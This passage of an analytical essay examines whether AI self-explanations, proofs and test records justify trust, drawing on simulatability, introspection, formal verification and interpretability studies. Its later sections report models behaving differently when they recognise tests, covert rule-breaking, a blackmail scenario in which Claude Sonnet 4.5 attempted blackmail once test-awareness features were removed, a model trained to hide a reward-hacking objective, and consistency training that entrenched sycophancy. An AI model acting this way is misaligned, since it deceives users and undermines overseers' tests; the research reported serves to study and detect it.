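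A reader who believed the explanation would have made the wrong prediction with some confidence. One pair of answers can't establish that GPT-5.2 generally prefers women, especially since the model answered each question only once. In the income questions, race, sex and age were no more likely than other features to make explanations misleading. Education and occupation, which matter more to the task, made them misleading more often.

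Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's next answer after reading it. The ten rates they report range from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is a little harsh, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases were probably difficult anyway, and in others the model may have answered unpredictably. But a rate of 6% or 7% in leading models would still matter to a hospital, because it couldn't tell from the explanations which ones were misleading.

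### One past answer is a short record

These gains show that an explanation usually adds information beyond a single past answer. But the redundancy claim is about everything we could learn from past behavior, and the predictors had seen only one example of it.

Some other results suggest that a longer record would have helped. Qwen 3 0.6B gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so anyone who had seen fifty of its answers could have predicted the next one without an explanation. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the predictors wrongly expected a different one between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with it. Explanations therefore helped partly by discouraging wrong predictions of a change, and experience of how often the model changes its answer might have done the same.

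Better predictors also gained less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and improved by 4.8 points with them, whereas Qwen 3 32B was right 65.0% of the time and improved by 11.9 points. Gemini had fewer errors to eliminate, but it also eliminated a smaller share of them, about 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. So a skilled observer may already know some of what the explanation contains.

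The study also gives only limited evidence against the projection reading, which denies that explanations help with untested conditions. Both questions in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in few respects. For Qwen 3 32B, the normalized gain fell steadily as the researchers allowed larger differences. An explanation of why a model diagnosed one patient with diabetes helped most in predicting its diagnoses of very similar patients.

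### People learned less than models did

All of Mayne's predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. It used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

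Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. In Mayne's terms, this is a normalized gain of about 5%. For one kind of follow-up question, accuracy fell slightly. But participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of one to five. Some of that rise may have come from considering the question twice, but it was far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy.

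Model judges in the same study appeared to gain much more, about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Part of this gain is probably due to the scoring. The judges could decide that they had too little information to predict an answer, and the weaker one started at 40.5% accuracy on one kind of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance. This suggests that refusals to guess counted as errors, so explanations could raise the score just by making the judge more willing to guess. On the questions that people had answered, a model judge agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time. Results from model predictors are therefore weak evidence about what human readers would learn.

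Participants' comments suggest that explanations worked better when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. One participant, for example, read that school lunch programs serve eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would not say that all students were guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the second question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed. Sometimes a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant took a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs as a sign of what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

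### The same answer explained by another model

An explanation can improve a prediction even if it has nothing to do with the model that gave the answer. A good account of the risk factors for heart disease might help a predictor because most competent models use those factors. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's own explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, then repeating the predictions. The table shows the normalized gains for the top three models in each family.

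| Family of the model to predict | With its own explanations | With other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers better than another model's explanations did. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's mentioned her low pay, junior position, age and education. The predictors then had to anticipate a model's answer about someone with more education who had been there longer. All five were right when given that model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's. Because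 both models had given the same first answer, that answer alone could not have shown the predictors which model gave more weight to length of service.

But the differences are small. They are in points of normalized gain, and correspond to between half a point and a little over one point of accuracy. Between 88% and 95% of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no special connection to the one being predicted. Nisbett and Wilson similarly suggested that a stranger could explain a shopper's choice as well as the shopper could, though here the model's own explanations helped slightly more.

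Mayne and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that self-explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior". It compared a model's explanation of its own answer with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Those models had seen no record of the first model's behavior, and each was explaining its own answer. The comparison shows that a model's own explanation helps predictors more than one from such a model. To find out whether the explanation adds anything to a record of past behavior, the researchers could have shown one group of predictors a hundred past answers and another group the same answers plus the explanation.

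### Models that predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a comparison, although it studied self-prediction rather than explanation. The researchers asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the". The model could not write out the completion or any reasoning first. The researchers then gave it the sentence separately to check the prediction.

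Untrained models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common result. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, using as many examples of Llama's behavior as Llama had received. Llama still predicted itself better, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. Binder and colleagues see this as evidence of introspection, which they define as access to facts about oneself that could not be derived from one's training data.

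Here the outsider did have a long record of the other model's behavior. If the result holds up, a model's statements about itself can contain information that a capable observer failed to get from thousands of past answers. That would be evidence against the view that statements of this kind add nothing to the record of past behavior.

But they may not be statements about reasons. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its behavior by internally simulating its answer and then reading off the second character. This could work perfectly even if the model had no information about why it would give that answer. Similarly, the shopper could have predicted which coat she would choose without knowing that its position would influence her. The method also worked only on simple tasks, and failed when the model had to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories.

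Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than another model can, even if it doesn't introspect. Two models with different training data or different built-in tendencies will find different things easy to learn. Suppose Anna and a visitor from abroad study Anna's old shopping lists and then predict what she will buy next week. Anna may do better only because the visitor keeps expecting her to shop like people in the visitor's own country. Anna's twin sister, who has no access to Anna's thoughts, might predict the list as well as Anna does.

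The same objection applies to the swapped explanations, because Mayne and colleagues deliberately took the substitutes from other model families. A nearly identical model might have written explanations that were just as useful. Someone who only wants to predict the next answer doesn't need to know whether the information comes from introspection or from similarity. But the difference matters for warranted trust, because if engineers damaged Anna's model, her twin's explanations would stay the same.

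In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it further so that its behavior changed, without giving it any examples of predictions about the new behavior. Its predictions shifted to match what it now did. A user who relied on these predictions would have received different ones after the change, so her trust could have changed with the system, as warranted trust requires. So far, this evidence covers only simple properties of short answers. It doesn't show that a model's account of a cancer diagnosis would adjust in the same way after an update.

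### Training a model to match its explanations

Developers could try to make explanations more accurate by training models on the tests themselves. Mayne and colleagues mention that their score could serve as a training target, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a general method in *Position*. Developers usually train a model by grading each answer separately. Pres and colleagues would also grade related answers together, for instance by subtracting 1 from the usual training score when a pair of answers is inconsistent.

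To test a chain of thought, a researcher would change the factors in the question that are described as decisive in the text, then check whether the answer changes as the text implies. A judge could do this without knowing the correct answer. Pres and colleagues think recognizing an inconsistency is much easier than writing a consistent response, so another language model could often act as the judge.

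The meaning of a good test result after such training depends on whether the training carries over to questions that nobody practiced. If a school gives its pupils the exam questions in advance, their marks are weaker evidence of what they know. But a pupil who practices arithmetic until she can pass any arithmetic exam has learned arithmetic.

Training could teach GPT-5.2 to state that it favors sparing women in the car cases, so that its explanation fits its existing behavior. Training could also teach it to continue straight ahead in both cases, so that its behavior fits the principle it stated. Pres and colleagues discuss both kinds of change. Either would make the explanation a better guide to the model's next answer.

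A model could also pass in worthless ways. It might learn to write that it had weighed all the relevant considerations, which is compatible with any answer. Pres and colleagues warn that models may similarly avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious, and they recommend also rewarding helpful, specific answers. A simulatability test would expose the vague explanation, because it would not help a predictor anticipate the model's answers. The model might also become consistent about men and women but not about doctors and criminals, if training included only the first kind of pair. Researchers could detect this only by keeping some kinds of question out of training.

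Consistency can also make a bad tendency more stable. Pres and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, in models built to study the problem. An explanation from such a model might predict its next answer very well even if that answer is wrong.

If training changed the behavior to fit the explanation, the explanation would work as a commitment, like the manager's remark about sales experience. For its stated principle to be a good guide to its choices, GPT-5.2 would need to have learned to follow the principle, including in dilemmas unlike those in its training, but it would not need insight into its own network. A user could find out whether it had learned this only from tests on such dilemmas.

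## Explanations that can be checked without trusting their source

A reader who can check an explanation herself doesn't need to know how well similar explanations have done in tests. Suppose a stranger tells her that 8,051 is not a prime number, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. She can multiply the two numbers and find that he is right, even if everything else he told her that day was false. If he had only assured her that 8,051 wasn't prime, she would have had to look for factors herself or use his record to decide whether to believe him.

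The multiplication is a justification, so it doesn't show her how he found the answer. He may have divided 8,051 by successive primes until 83 worked. He may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or he may have looked it up. Premise 3 is about evidence that an explanation is faithful, and she doesn't need that evidence to accept this answer, so the example is more a case outside the premise than a counterexample to it.

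Some true answers have no check this simple. The number 8,053 is prime, but no single multiplication shows it. With school arithmetic, the reader would have to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89. Mathematicians know shorter ways to prove that a large number is prime, but she would have to learn more mathematics to follow them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical research is usually much harder to check than a multiplication. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

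Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and a reader can run the check on her own computer even if she doesn't understand the proof.

She still has to trust the kernel, which could contain a mistake. But it is small enough for specialists to inspect, and the same kernel checks everyone's proofs, so its reliability doesn't depend on the AI system that wrote this proof.

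A more serious risk is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Suppose a company claims to have proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If its programmers accidentally defined "prime" so that every odd number counted, the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept this proof. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

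OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

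OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

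For the results without Lean proofs, a reader who isn't an expert is again in the position premise 3 describes. She can consider how often the model's other proofs have held up, or wait for a specialist. The overall figure of 42% may also be a poor guide to her own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard found a formal proof for only one of the 30 manuscripts he looked at that related to his specialty.

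Even a Lean proof may not verify what the accompanying paper says. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result is true are reading an argument that Lean did not check.

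A successful check also supports trust only in the checked result. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one of those problems, the release covers about 9% of them. Someone deciding how far to trust the model's next proof would need to know what happened with the other problems, and Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the ones the model failed to solve.

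Lean can't show how the model found a proof, either. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It also said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results. A correct proof also doesn't reveal where its ideas came from. Scientific American reported that the key step in a proof by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Noticing this required people who knew the literature.

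### Advice that people can check

If people can check a system's explanations, the system can help them even when it is usually wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of Avery, who classifies 80% of images correctly without help. Avery then gets an AI assistant that is right only 10% of the time. That record alone would be a good reason to ignore the assistant, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery can therefore accept the correct answers and classify the other images alone, which raises Avery's accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

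Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. They judge success by whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. In one of their examples, the system says that a maze has a way through and highlights a path. A person can check this by following the path, which is much quicker than finding one. This check can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because if the highlighted path runs into a wall, there may still be another way through.

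They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, the person and the system together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in each of those, people did just as well without the explanations if they saw the system's recommendations and confidence scores.

This pattern is suspiciously neat. Fok and Weld were reviewing published experiments, so they could have known the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes were also all in maze solving or question answering, while many of the failures involved predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody can verify at the time of the decision. But both the successes and the failures include experiments with multiple-choice questions, so the type of task is probably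 not the whole explanation.

The same kind of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm, she can rely on the encyclopedia without having to trust the system. But suppose the system calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what the system relied on, but she would still have to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

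Fok and Weld conclude that for an isolated decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether a person can use it to verify the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

### A loan decision in three questions

Some models are simple enough that a person can check how they reach all their answers. Suppose a bank makes its loan decisions with this decision tree:

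1. Do the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her yearly income? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does she own a home worth more than the loan? If so, approve the loan. If not, refuse it.
3. Has she missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse the loan. If not, approve it.

An applicant earns $50,000 a year, owes $15,000 and missed a payment in March. Her debts are 30% of her income, so the bank goes to question 3 and refuses her. She can see that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment, and that owning a home would have made no difference.

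She can also work out what the tree would decide about people unlike anyone who has applied so far. For instance, a homeowner with enormous debts and a long history of missed payments would get the loan, because the tree never checks missed payments for people with large debts. She can find this flaw just by reading the tree.

Premise 3 is false in this case. She doesn't need a record of accurate explanations to know that the rules describe the process, because they are the process. She does need to trust that the bank uses this tree and enters the right figures. If it does, she can predict every decision from the tree, but she can't learn from it whether 40% is a sensible limit. The bank can learn that only from how earlier borrowers repaid their loans.

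Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts about a person. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about a defendant's age, sex and previous offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

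However, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that early rule-based AI was readable but limited, and that much of the success of later models came from internal representations nobody could read. Even a decision tree with a million possible endings, too large for anyone to read, would be poor at recognizing a tumor from the individual pixels of a scan. Rudin described more readable networks for images, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored ones. A user can see which parts were matched, but a large network still computes how similar they are.

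Another objection is that a model may be readable only to experts. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as relative to the person, so the same model can be clear to its developers and opaque to everyone else. If question 3 asked whether the applicant's "revolving utilization" was above 0.6, she could follow the rule without knowing that the term meant the share of her credit limit she was using.

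Readability may not improve individual decisions much, either. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which people did not make significantly better decisions with readable models than with explanations added afterwards. These results don't count against the applicant's discovery about homeowners, which concerned a flaw in the bank's rules rather than a mistake about one person.

### Proving how accurate a network is

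Nobody can read a large network the way the applicant reads the tree. But researchers who understand part of how a network works can sometimes use that understanding to prove how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had about 8,300 parameters and had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

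For each network *M*, the researchers wanted a number *b* for which they could prove that

average accuracy of *M* over all possible lists ≥ *b*

One way to do this is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But it quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, since there are more than a billion billion lists of ten numbers.

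The researchers therefore studied how the networks worked. A network gave each number in the list a weight and copied the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so in a list containing 47 and 50, the 50 had about 41 times as much weight as the 47. The order of the list hardly mattered. When the researchers removed the parts of the network that responded to order, its accuracy stayed the same.

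This knowledge let them prove something about every list after examining far fewer cases. In one proof they directly considered only lists with at most three different numbers. The table compares three of their 102 methods, using averages over all the networks.

| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the separate parts of the network and the unimportance of order | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
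| Use more details of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needed about four million times less calculation than the first and still proved an accuracy of 95.3%. The third needed even less calculation but proved a much lower accuracy, because the researchers' understanding was incomplete. Wherever they couldn't explain part of a network, they had to assume that it reduced accuracy as much as possible.

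This assumption can greatly weaken what researchers are able to prove. Suppose the right number is ahead of the next-highest-scoring one by 50 points, and 100 effects that nobody understands each add or subtract one point from that lead. If the effects are unrelated, together they will typically change the lead by about 10 points, and the network will almost never make a mistake. But unless the researchers can rule out all 100 effects reducing the lead at once, they have to allow for a loss of 100 points, and they can't prove that the network gets this list right.

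The same assumption makes the proofs safe to rely on. Each method's general argument holds for any network of this design, so if the researchers had misunderstood the mechanism, they would have proved a lower accuracy, but the proof would still be valid. A skeptic can accept the result without believing their account of the network, just as the reader can multiply 83 by 97 without believing the stranger. Unlike the multiplication, the proof covers the network's future answers, even for lists nobody has tried.

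However, the guarantee is an average over equally likely lists. The evidence that the networks copied numbers correctly was weaker for numbers below about seven. Only about 0.01% of lists contain nothing but such numbers, so a network could get all of those lists wrong with almost no effect on its average. The guarantee would be of little use to someone who had only lists like these.

Researchers can also use compact proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network and an explanation of it, then calculates the accuracy that the explanation helps to prove. An explanation gets no credit for sounding convincing. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding. They also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that more faithful explanations led to better guarantees.

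These networks are about 20 million times smaller than the 175-billion-parameter model in Lanham's experiments. Gross and colleagues say a key obstacle to compact proofs is that unexplained effects accumulate, and a larger network has more places for them to build up. Wu and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects, but those networks were also very small.

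A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of a correct answer. That is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. For a diagnostic system, the definition would have to give the correct diagnosis for every possible scan, and doctors can't write one that does. A hospital could still try to prove something narrower, for instance that changing the patient's name never changes the diagnosis.

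## Systems that behave alike in tests but reason differently

A hospital that cannot prove how accurate its diagnostic system is will mostly rely on how the system did in tests. But two systems can pass the same tests by different methods, and the method may affect what they do next. People may therefore need some idea of how a system works before they can predict its behavior from its test results. If so, trust based on behavior needs outside support, as trust in explanations does, even though it looks safer because nobody has to believe the system's account of itself.

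### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. He used it to argue against an idea behind the Turing test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

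Suppose a huge team of programmers writes out every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and stores them in a machine. To give the machine a definite personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is over.

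The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and would do, while only one was intelligent, because they process information differently.

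Nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logical point but argues that it makes no practical difference. Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it can handle more than half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks 1,000 possible conversations at random, a system without that capacity has less than a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of handling over three quarters of them sensibly.

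Shieber then uses physics to rule out memorization. He takes an estimate that the universe can store 10¹²⁰ bits of information and generously raises it to 10²⁰⁰. Each character of written English carries about one bit, so the number of possible conversations doubles with every character. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is roughly 10²⁰⁰, a table the size of this universe could only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. A system that does well in longer, randomly chosen conversations can't have memorized them all. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he argues that accounting for communication time makes the limit even shorter.

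Here, as in the mechanic's test of the spark plugs, behavior reveals something about the process behind it. But this inference rules out only one kind of process, and it assumes a limit on what the machine could contain, which the judge doesn't learn from the conversation. It also depends on sampling the questions at random, because a machine with 3,000 stored answers could have a perfect record on a published set of 3,000 questions and be useless for anything else.

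Block's example also doesn't show that people must understand a system before they can trust it. Under a contract to reply sensibly for an hour, his machine is as trustworthy as Aunt Bertha. If two systems would behave alike in every case a contract covers, a person who only wants it kept has no reason to care which one she has. How the systems work matters to her because she never sees every case. Once the hour was over, the machine would have no stored reply, while Aunt Bertha would keep talking.

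### Three thousand tests without a failure

A smaller table makes the limits of a test record easier to calculate. Suppose two machines add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which gives a million possible sums. One looks up its answers in a table that clerks typed in by hand. The other adds column by column, carrying when needed. A tester picks 3,000 sums at random, and both machines get all of them right.

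If a machine gets a fraction *p* of all sums wrong, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all of them is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. A machine with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, which is why statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (With no failures in *n* tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.) Even this impressive result is compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses, and the table could contain 1,000 wrong entries anywhere in it.

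The tester can conclude much more about the other machine if she knows that it adds by columns. If it got 7 + 8 wrong in the units column, one sum in a hundred would be wrong, and the chance of missing the mistake in 3,000 random tests is less than one in a trillion. She can also expect the same method to work for longer numbers if the machine has more columns, whereas the table has no entry for 1,000 + 1. The two machines have the same record, but this one's record is better evidence because she knows what produced it.

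When software must almost never fail, engineers can't practically run it long enough to confirm this from its record alone. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. To establish that rate with 95% confidence from a perfect record alone, engineers would have to run the system for about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years.

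Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less as testing goes on. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

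All these figures assume that the test cases are statistically representative of actual use. Suppose a hospital tests its diagnostic system on 3,000 scans without a failure and then buys a new scanner, which produces 2% of its scans. If the system fails on a quarter of those, it will fail in 0.5% of all cases, which is five times the upper bound from the tests. The calculation was correct, but the bound applied only to scans like those tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

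Every new scan differs from the tested ones in many ways, and to decide which differences matter, the hospital has to assume something about what the system responds to. If all the tests took place in March, the hospital won't repeat them in April, because nobody thinks the system responds to the month. It probably should repeat them for the new scanner, because the system may well respond to how a scanner renders tissue. The same kind of assumption separates the program that recognizes spiders from the one that recognizes webs.

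Random sampling is the usual way to avoid such assumptions. If testers draw cases at random from actual use, they don't need to know which features matter, because all of them will appear in about their usual proportions. This works well while use stays the same, but testers can't sample next year's patients, who may differ from this year's. Every test also differs from ordinary use in that someone is testing the system, and random sampling can't remove that difference.

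### When a system recognizes a test

A restaurant whose cooks know the health inspector by sight may have a perfect inspection record. The record is accurate, but it might not be much evidence of what the kitchen is like on other days, and more inspections by the same person wouldn't help.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported a similar problem with two reasoning models they had trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, OpenAI's o3 took such actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognizing a test made covert actions less frequent. They could not rule out that this explained some of the improvement.

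In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of recognition more directly by testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office. The model reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

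The researchers then identified patterns inside the network that correspond to words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and removed them while the model worked. With the patterns removed, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

The first result looks like the perfect record in the previous example. No attempts in 180 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on the rate of attempts, and the rate when the model did not recognize the test was four times that. The bound is only a rough guide, because the runs used six versions of one scenario and so were not independent samples from a wider range of scenarios. The original record was accurate for a model that recognizes this scenario as a test, but it could not show how the model would act otherwise.

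The 7% is not an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office either. Removing those patterns may have disturbed its reasoning in other ways, and most real offices don't give an AI system such a neat opportunity for blackmail. The model still refused in the large majority of the altered runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong whatever its situation. So recognition was only one cause of the perfect record.

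Extrinsic trust requires a test that only a system capable of upholding the contract could pass, and a test the system can recognize may not meet that requirement. A defender of behavioral evidence could answer that the hospital should compare test results with results in use. This comparison needs no theory of how the system reasons and would reveal a large difference, but only after failures had happened and somebody had noticed them. In both studies, researchers found the problem by looking at evidence about the models' reasoning.

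### Looking for causes inside a network

Interpretability researchers call a pattern in the lists of numbers inside a network a "feature" if it corresponds to something a person would recognize, such as a country or a type of mistake. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a calculation in steps. As with the network and the whiskers, researchers have to change a feature to learn whether the model uses it.

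Gurnee and colleagues found their patterns with a method they call the Jacobian lens. Let *h* be the list of numbers at some middle layer, and *z* the list at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. They calculated how a small change in *h* changes *z*, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*

Multiplying the internal state *h* by *J* estimates the state's usual effect on the last layer. The model's own final step, which turns the last layer into a score for every word, then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. The internal state tends to make the model say the words near the top of this list, now or later. The averaging is meant to exclude words that the state would produce only in one unusual context.

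One test sentence was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens's list at the middle layers included "spider", although the word appeared nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the unstated middle step changed the answer to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

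The spider pattern might contain some of the pattern for 8, in which case the exchange would have altered the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also exchanged the patterns that represent the answers. These exchanges took effect about 17% of the network's depth later, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then retrieved the number of legs.

In 2025, other researchers at Anthropic used an earlier method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths through the network. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

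That is a good justification, because the steps do lead to 95, but the model used a different method. It might use the steps it described if it wrote out the columns before answering. A user who believed the explanation might expect the model to add six-digit numbers just as reliably, since carrying works for numbers of any length. But an estimate and a last digit determine the sum only if the estimate is within about five of the right answer, and estimating that closely is much harder with six digits. The user could not have learned which method the model used from its correct answer to 36 + 59.

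Other calculations inside a model can look more like the method taught in school. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues saw 21 reach the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then the answer, 49. They confirmed the order by intervening at those depths. The two findings concern different models and different calculations, so neither shows whether models in general calculate the way their explanations describe.

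### Models with a planted fault

Researchers can test internal evidence on models they have deliberately given a fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model also learned to conceal from users that exploiting these biases was its objective. Several teams then investigated the model without being told its objective.

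Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams could search the model's training data as well as examine its internals, so their success doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed, although people often cite it as evidence that looking inside is valuable.

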